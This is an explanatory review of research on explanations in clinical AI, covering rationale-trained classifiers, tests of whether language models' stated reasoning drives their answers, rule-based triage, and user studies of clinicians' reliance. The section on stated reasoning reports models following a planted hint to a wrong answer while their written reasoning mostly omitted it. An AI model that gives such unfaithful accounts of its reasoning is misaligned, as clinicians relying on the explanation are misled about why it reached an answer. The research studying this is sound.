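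Adding small numbers of rationales had erratic effects. The standard model never identified thyroid cancer correctly when trained on reports alone. With 100 added rationales for each of ten common cancers, its F1 for thyroid cancer was 0.226, and with 1,000 it was 0.089. This variation looks more like unstable training than an effect of the rationales. Keeping only the passages with high sufficiency scores did not consistently help.

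Another experiment suggests why the passages add so little. When Metzner and colleagues deleted the highlighted passages from the training reports, the standard model's accuracy on complete test reports was 0.881, almost the same as with nothing deleted. When they trained it on the passages alone, its accuracy was 0.801. The specialists had marked good evidence, but the reports contained many other clues, some of which may have been shortcuts.

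The gain in explainability was small as well. On 2,446 test reports, the researchers measured how many of the words with the most attention fell inside the passages marked by specialists. Training with rationales gave the most overlap, but for attention to single words, adding more reports worked about as well. Rationales had a clearer advantage only for attention to phrases. The overlap measures plausibility, and the researchers acknowledge the dispute over whether attention explains a prediction.

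### Learning to predict and explain together

A model can also learn to produce the label and the rationale together. An early example, *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text* (Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz, 2020), describes a network that reads clinical notes and predicts sepsis (AUC 0.75) and death (AUC 0.78). The network has an explicit attention layer to make it interpretable. Domain experts found its rationales informative, but their ratings could not establish that the rationales were faithful.

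Newer systems write out the reasons for their predictions. In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) used notes from a telephone health line in Alberta, Canada, where nurses choose among 12 recommendations, from home care to an immediate emergency department visit. The training set had about 171,000 notes. The team fine-tuned T5, a language model that turns one text into another, in two stages.

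In the first stage, T5 learns only to write a reason for each note. In the second, it learns to predict the recommendation and to write a reason for it, with the loss

L = α L(label) + (1 − α) L(reason)

where α rises from 0 to 0.7 early in training and then stays there. To write a reason, T5 receives the note together with a recommendation. At first this is the nurse's recommendation, but once the software is in use, T5 will have to explain its own prediction, which may be wrong. The team therefore replaces the nurse's recommendation with T5's prediction more and more often, until it does so 90% of the time.

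With the medium-sized T5, macro F1 for the recommendation was 59.9%, compared with 57.1% for fine-tuning on labels alone. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, rated on a five-point scale how well each reason justified the predicted recommendation. The average rating was 4.37, compared with 4.05 and 4.09 for two versions of an older method that also learns from reasons.

The method has a weakness that the team does not discuss. When T5 predicts the wrong recommendation in training, it is still trained to produce the reason for the right one. If T5 predicts home care for a baby who is gasping for air, it learns to follow "home care" with a reason for going to the emergency department. This should make the reason describe the patient better, but it also trains T5 to rely less on its own prediction.

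The team's tests do not settle whether this matters. Without the gradual switch to T5's own predictions, F1 for the recommendation fell from 59.9% to 57.3%, but the similarity between generated and reference reasons hardly changed. So the switch, which was meant to align the explanations, mainly improved the predictions. T5 also generates the reason after the recommendation, so the reason cannot have influenced it.

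The reference reasons are another concern. The nurses' reasons were criteria from a protocol, such as an earache with moderate pain, and so were close to domain-based explanations. For the full dataset, however, the team used reasons that a language model wrote after receiving the note and the recommendation. No clinician rated the results, which the team lists as a limitation.

*MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the reasons from that of the labels. The team had language models write step-by-step reasoning for 10,400 hospital admissions, from symptoms to diagnoses to discharge codes. A program compared the answer at each step with an online medical encyclopedia or the recorded codes, and the models tried again if the answer did not match well enough. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes on this reasoning and, for comparison, on the same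 cases with only the answers.

The reasoning raised macro F1 for the discharge codes by 1.7 to 6.9 points over answers alone, and from 16.6% to 20.9% for the largest model. Micro F1 did not improve at every model size. More labelled cases may again help more than reasons, because an encoder trained on at least 50 times as many admissions reached a macro F1 of 25.5%, though its micro F1 was much lower.

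The predictions improved, but the reasons given for them did not. Clinicians rated reasons from 42 admissions without knowing which had gone through the checking process. They judged that about 67% of the reasons given for a code supported that specific code, with no measurable difference between checked and unchecked reasons. A program that checks only the answers can accept a correct answer even when the argument for it is poor.

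### Did the stated reasoning produce the answer?

When a language model writes its reasoning before its answer, only an experiment can show whether the reasoning influenced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes, points out that a checklist can verify what a model wrote but not why the model wrote it.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question behind each step. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

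This experiment, like the similar one by Bolla and colleagues, probably understates how much of the evidence the models used, because several facts can point to the same diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues found that the cited concepts mattered more in harder questions, which probably contain fewer redundant clues.

Removing steps slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models, although Afolabi and colleagues conclude that it improved answers more often than it harmed them. Their conclusion depends on calculating the rate of improvement only among questions the model had first got wrong, and the rate of harm only among those it had first got right. ChatGPT had about eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so a few corrections produced a high rate of improvement.

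Their other main experiment is more convincing because the researchers planted the cause themselves. They added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer:

| Model | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | About half the time |
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The written medical reasoning for these answers usually left out the hint that had changed them. A program searched for mentions of the hint using fixed patterns, so it may have missed subtle ones. Clinical notes contain similar hints, such as "GP suspects gastroenteritis". If a model's answer followed such a line but its explanation cited only symptoms, a colleague's opinion would look like an independent reading of the evidence.

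Another option is to edit the reasoning itself. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut short language models' reasoning on four sets of medical questions, deleted steps or replaced a decisive word, then let the models continue to an answer. Accuracy typically did not change. Asking the models to reason first also made them no more accurate than asking for the answer directly. The models could still see the original question, so they could have solved it again without the damaged reasoning. The results still support the view that the models did not need the written steps for these questions.

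Xu and colleagues also changed the questions, for instance by reversing a negation, swapping "mild" and "severe", or altering the patient's age. On their main measure, the reasoning failed to mention the new fact and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. In one example, the question changed from preventing acute mountain sickness to preventing chronic mountain sickness, and a small Llama model kept reasoning about the acute form.

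The 72.9% rate overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Good reasoning can also omit an irrelevant change in age. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but answered only 24% of the questions correctly, so a low rate doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

Most of the models Xu and colleagues tested are small, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier, as do the three Afolabi and colleagues used. Exam questions are also easy to answer without reasoning, since they are short and have a fixed list of options. A model may depend more on what it has written down when it reads a long record with conflicting findings, but these experiments do not test that.

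### Reasons recorded as rules

A system can avoid a gap between its decision and its explanation if the decision consists of recorded steps. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps nurses find emergencies among more than 50,000 WhatsApp messages a month. In the first version, a language model decided whether a message was urgent and wrote a reason. Staff had to read those reasons one message at a time to find out why the model made mistakes.

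In the new version, the language model only picks out symptoms and context, using a list of 184 symptoms that clinicians had drawn up. A set of 231 rules, also written by clinicians, then makes the decision. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first. The explanation is the rule that applied. The team tested four versions on 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies. The table leaves out a version of the new system that did not infer the patient's context from the message, which did about as well as the full system:

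| System | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a list of danger signs | 0.565 | 0.606 |
| Language model with the rules in its instructions | 0.837 | 0.689 |
| Language model extracts symptoms, rules decide | 0.810 | 0.702 |

Most of the improvement came from writing down the clinicians' rules. Taking the decision away from the language model made no clear difference to accuracy, since recall in the last two rows differs by about four emergencies. But it lets staff trace a mistake to the translation, the extracted symptoms, the context or a missing rule, and clinicians have added 48 rules since the system went into use. This version costs 1.5 times as much to run as the second version. The extraction step can still fail for reasons nobody can see, as in any symptom pipeline.

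*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a less strict design called Decision2Care. A model assigns probabilities to named options, such as diagnosis codes, and fixed rules turn those probabilities into actions. The system records the question, the probabilities and the patient's data at each step, so a reviewer can remove a test result and run the decision again. The record shows which probability led to an action, but not how the model computed it.

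Some systems generate an explanation from the patient's record. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes one for dengue, malaria and influenza that works from tables of patient data, not notes. An earlier program scores each disease using a knowledge graph, a network of medical facts. The new system turns the earlier program's output into recorded steps, each with the facts used, the name of the rule, the conclusion and a reason or source. It can recommend a confirmatory test only if the test's result is missing and a list approved by clinicians includes that test for the disease.

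The system distinguishes whether a finding was measured, how completely the data describe it, and whether it supports the disease, rather than combining these into a single "no". To test whether these distinctions matter, Das and colleagues relabelled incomplete or non-supporting findings as missing in 90 explanations, which changed the recommendations in 20 of them. In ten dengue cases, treating a partly described warning sign as missing removed the advice to seek urgent review.

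Das and colleagues checked 33,867 explanations for 11,289 patients. Numbers copied from one part of the system to another matched in every case, and labels for measured and missing findings agreed 99.29% of the time. In a separate test, a checking program found all 450 errors the team had planted, such as invented rule names and false patient facts.

The team claims only that its explanations can be audited, not that they are clinically correct. They use "proof" to mean a record that someone can inspect. This record is incomplete because some steps list at most eight findings and it begins after the earlier program has scored the disease. The automatic checks compare each recommendation with the approved list, not with the patient's needs, so a bad recommendation would pass if it were on the list.

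## What happens when people use the explanations

A surgeon given a classifier's score of 0.83 can err by following it when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right. If the argument for domain-based explanations is correct, surgeons who see the findings behind the score will make both errors less often. Researchers call the goal of reducing both errors appropriate reliance. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes the evidence that explanations achieve it as mixed.

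Many studies measure users' preferences, their trust in the system, or how often they accept its advice, which are easier to measure than the quality of their decisions. The CHiRPE team, for example, asked 28 experts which explanation format they preferred. Higher scores on these measures don't necessarily mean better decisions, because a surgeon who trusts every recommendation more will also follow more of the wrong ones.

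Average accuracy can mislead too. Let q be the share of cases in which the advice is right. Suppose an explanation raises users' accuracy by g points in those cases and lowers it by h points in the others. The overall change is

q × g − (1 − q) × h

If the model is right 80% of the time, an explanation that only makes people more likely to follow its advice will usually raise their average accuracy, even though they catch fewer of its mistakes. Studies therefore need to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

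### Concepts for emails and birds

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments with 705 lay participants. Each participant sorted ten items into two classes, without being told which answers were right. The team randomly assigned people to work alone or with advice from concept bottleneck models, which compute a label from named concepts. People with advice saw the label alone, the label and six concepts marked as detected or not, or concepts they could change to see how the prediction responded. Everyone who got advice received eight correct labels and two wrong ones.

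In the first experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart in photographs, using features such as a striped chest.

| Help | Emails, accuracy | Birds, accuracy | Birds, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
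| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and concepts users could change | 83% | 83% | 89% |

People judged emails more accurately with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three kinds did not differ significantly overall. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Only two emails in ten had a wrong label, so this 13-point gain adds less than three points to the average. The overall figures imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right, so the concepts helped people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice more often.

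This result supports the argument for explanations, but the evidence is weak because each participant judged only two such emails and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

With birds, people did significantly better with either version that showed concepts than with no help, but not with the label alone. The improvement was in cases where the model was right. When the model was wrong, people were right about 69% of the time without help, 55% with the label and 50% with concepts they could not change, according to estimates from rounded overall percentages. None of these differences was significant, but there is no sign that showing the concepts helped anyone catch an error.

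Letting people change the concepts worked better for birds than for emails. Participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected bird features and only 5% of the correct ones. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed something and 79% when they did not. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, with no gain in accuracy. This may be because whether an email applies time pressure is more debatable than whether a bird's chest is striped.

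About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird results, accuracy rose to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone. That comparison is no longer randomized, since people who chose to change concepts may also be more careful. The researchers counter that the same exclusion made no difference with emails. This is somewhat reassuring, but being careful may have helped more with the birds because that task was less familiar.

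The team concludes that concepts help if users find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and interact with the model. The two experiments differed in both task difficulty and the clarity of the concepts, so they cannot show which mattered. If clarity matters, fever and rebound tenderness should work better as concepts than "ideas of guilt".

Overall trust in the model did not differ between the formats. But people who had changed concepts agreed less strongly than people who saw only the label that the system could outperform a novice. In the bird experiment, the group that had changed concepts was also the most accurate.

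### What makes clinicians accept advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after receiving a recommendation, which came alone, with SHAP scores or with a clinical explanation. Each format covered six written cases. Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with either other format, and those who accepted more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

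This result supports translating word or feature scores into clinical terms, at least if the aim is to get people to use the software. But accepting a wrong recommendation also raises the acceptance score, so the result doesn't show that anyone made better decisions.

A randomised trial of 356 clinicians tested software that made oncology treatment advice easier to check by splitting it into separate claims and linking each one to a guideline. The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, an effect of 0.94 standard deviations. More traditional ways of making the advice transparent had effects of 0.25 to 0.50.

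The extra trust may be deserved, because a doctor can follow a link to check a claim. However, trust ratings do not measure whether the doctors followed the links, or whether they would have trusted bad advice less. A claim can also match the guideline and still be wrong for the patient, for instance because the software missed a kidney problem in the record.

Clinicians tend to reject answers when the reasoning looks bad. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked several systems' answers by how willing they were to rely on them. In 265 cases they preferred the visible reasoning of GPT-o3, a language model that could use tools, and ranked its answer first in 153 of these. In 50 other cases they rejected its reasoning as circular or invented, and ranked its answer first only once. Rejecting an answer because of its reasoning makes sense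 if the reasoning produced the answer, but the experiments in the previous section suggest that it often did not.

### Three formats in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues measured decisions directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had about 55 words of text and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group had no help. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

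| Format | Advice correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.)

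Step-by-step reasoning did best, 7.2 points ahead of the format with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with little or no explanation, although the cases with wrong advice differed between groups.

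Part of the lead may come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 16 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The lead remained after the team adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct. When the team instead adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the lead was 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9. In cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with little or no explanation, and the reasoning had no significant effect.

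The poor result for the ranked list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider alternative diagnoses. The team suggests that a list of five named options looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else.

Mistakes in the explanations hardly affected what the radiologists did. When the diagnosis was right, they followed step-by-step advice 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was not. They don't seem to have used the explanation to check the advice. They also found the three formats about equally helpful, so asking them would not have identified the format with the best results.

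### Written reasons and obedience

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared lay people with doctors. In its first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 skin photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They saw the model's prediction, which was right for ten of the photographs, and its confidence. These appeared either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the image, similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures.

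Written reasons had the largest effect on accuracy, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was right, they raised accuracy by 13.4 points over people's unaided answers, compared with 8.6 points for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with written reasons and by 14.6 with the prediction alone. Since most of the advice was right, written reasons still produced a larger average gain (7.7 points against 4.8). Three dermatologists judged some of the reasons to be poor, but lay people followed correct advice more often when it came with poor written reasons than when it came with poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images.

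In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern among 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right (73% of cases) and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The researchers think the students could not tell good recommendations from bad ones because the software's explanations were equally persuasive for both.

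The formula at the start of the section gives the level of model accuracy at which an explanation stops helping on average. The table compares advice that comes with each explanation to the same advice without one.

| Experiment | Effect when advice was right, in points | Effect when advice was wrong, in points | Explanation helps if the model is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | About 0 | +13 | No minimum |
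| Bogani and colleagues, birds | +5 | About −5 | About 50% |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% |
| Khanna and colleagues, medical students | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% |

Most software that a hospital would consider buying meets these thresholds. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and a missed melanoma or a burst appendix does far more harm than an unnecessary test. It also assumes that people would respond the same way to a model with a different error rate. Current language models are much more accurate than the GPT-4 models in these experiments, which favours explanations on average, but users will also encounter errors less often and may be less prepared for them.

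### Whether expertise protects

In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each of 12 photographs. The advice they received was right about 79% of the time. It raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points overall, by 25.8 when they saw only the prediction and by 17.7 when they also saw written reasons. The difference between the two formats could easily be due to chance.

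Wrong advice hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, but this is weak support for the researchers' description of them as resilient. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't lower accuracy, so it could barely fall however often they followed bad advice. Better evidence is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the advice more than the physicians did.

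Written reasons helped the physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be useful even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a surgeon who knows when to be unsure can order another scan.

Whether participants saw the advice before or after making their own diagnosis also mattered. Among physicians given written reasons, seeing the advice first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and hardly helped afterwards. The two positions are compatible, since a doctor who has already decided may ignore good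 suggestions as well as bad ones.

Physicians trained in the use of AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, its suggestions contained serious errors that had been added deliberately. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group exposed to the errors did significantly worse. The trial varied the quality of the advice but not the explanation, so it can't show how much the wording contributed.

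### True findings and a wrong diagnosis

Wrong advice is especially persuasive if its explanation is factually correct. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images with advice that was right 70% of the time. They saw the advice alone for 20 images, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, regardless of whether the advice was right.

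Overall, the explanation formats did not differ significantly. When the advice was wrong, however, accuracy with written explanations was 6.2 points lower than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with both together. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis when it came with a relatively accurate written explanation than when it came with none.

A serious difficulty with domain-based explanations is that they can make a wrong prediction more convincing. Suppose the patient in the example note has gastroenteritis. The explanation "vomiting, no appetite, pain in the right lower abdomen" would be true, and a surgeon who checked each finding against the note would be more convinced of appendicitis. Checking findings can expose an extraction error, such as a fever the patient never had, but it doesn't show whether the model gave true findings too much weight or left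 out findings that point to another disease.

The participants still liked written explanations best, and about 78% ranked them first or second among the four formats. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the same classifier supplied all the advice.

Combining the two formats was the most useful option when the explanation matched the advice, that is, when it was mostly correct for right advice and mostly incorrect for wrong advice. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match the advice, people tended to do better without one. Participants also took longer with a written explanation, averaging about 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 seconds without an explanation.

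### From images and emails to clinical notes

Only the email experiment used a text classifier, and its users were lay people doing a nonmedical task. The sparrow, dermatology and chest X-ray experiments used images. The radiologists had images with a short text, and the ChatGPT trial used written cases but a chatbot instead of a classifier. The blood product and oncology studies concerned treatment recommendations. None of these teams measured the decisions clinicians made when given a clinical text classifier's diagnosis with and without the findings behind it.

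Written reasons probably also increase agreement with wrong advice when the classifier reads text. This effect appeared among lay people judging skin photographs and among doctors and students reading X-rays, and it doesn't seem to depend on the input being a picture. A fluent paragraph about a discharge summary should be at least as persuasive as one about an image.

The size of the effect is harder to predict. A surgeon may check less than a radiologist, who has the image in view, because rereading a long record can take several minutes. But a text-based system can quote the line that a finding came from, and "denies fever" is easier to verify than an irregular border on a mole. The email result gives some reason to hope that named concepts affect people differently from persuasive prose. A row of six boxes marked "detected" or "not detected" contains no argument, and it shows which concepts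 are absent as well as which are present. No experiment here compared named concepts with persuasive prose on the same task.

Participants in the experiments also received wrong advice in roughly 17 to 35% of cases, and they worked in a single session without feedback. A clinician who uses a system for months sees how some patients turn out and may learn which recommendations to distrust, or may stop reading the explanations.

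### More trust without better decisions

Explanations increase trust in some studies but not in others. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model significantly raised both trust and people's sense that they understood an AI's decisions. The middle half of the trust ratings rose from between 3 and 4 to between 4 and 5. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* describes research in which interpretability had no significant effect on trust. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the system, but people were more confident when the system was more certain of its advice.

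In a survey of US adults covered by *Healthcare Purchasing News' Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), the accuracy of a medical AI affected people's choices more than any other attribute, though a clinician's involvement also made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI. Survey respondents can be told how accurate each system is, but at the bedside nobody knows whether a particular prediction is right, and the explanation is the only thing on the screen that seems to show whether it is.

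Increased trust is therefore dangerous if the explanation is unfaithful. For the classifier that relied on the word "denies", a faithful explanation would rightly lower the surgeon's trust, while a fluent paragraph about migrating pain would raise it. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) warns of this misplaced confidence. A developer who chose between the two explanations by asking surgeons which one they trusted would pick the paragraph.

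The harm from a persuasive explanation may not appear where the developer tests the system. In the earlier example, a rule that relied on "denies" was right for 80% of patients at one hospital and 50% at another. Suppose an explanation makes surgeons ten percentage points more likely to follow the rule, whether it is right or wrong, and that they would otherwise have made the opposite decision. At the first hospital, their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points. At the second, their trust rises just as much and they follow ten more of every hundred wrong recommendations, but their accuracy does not improve.
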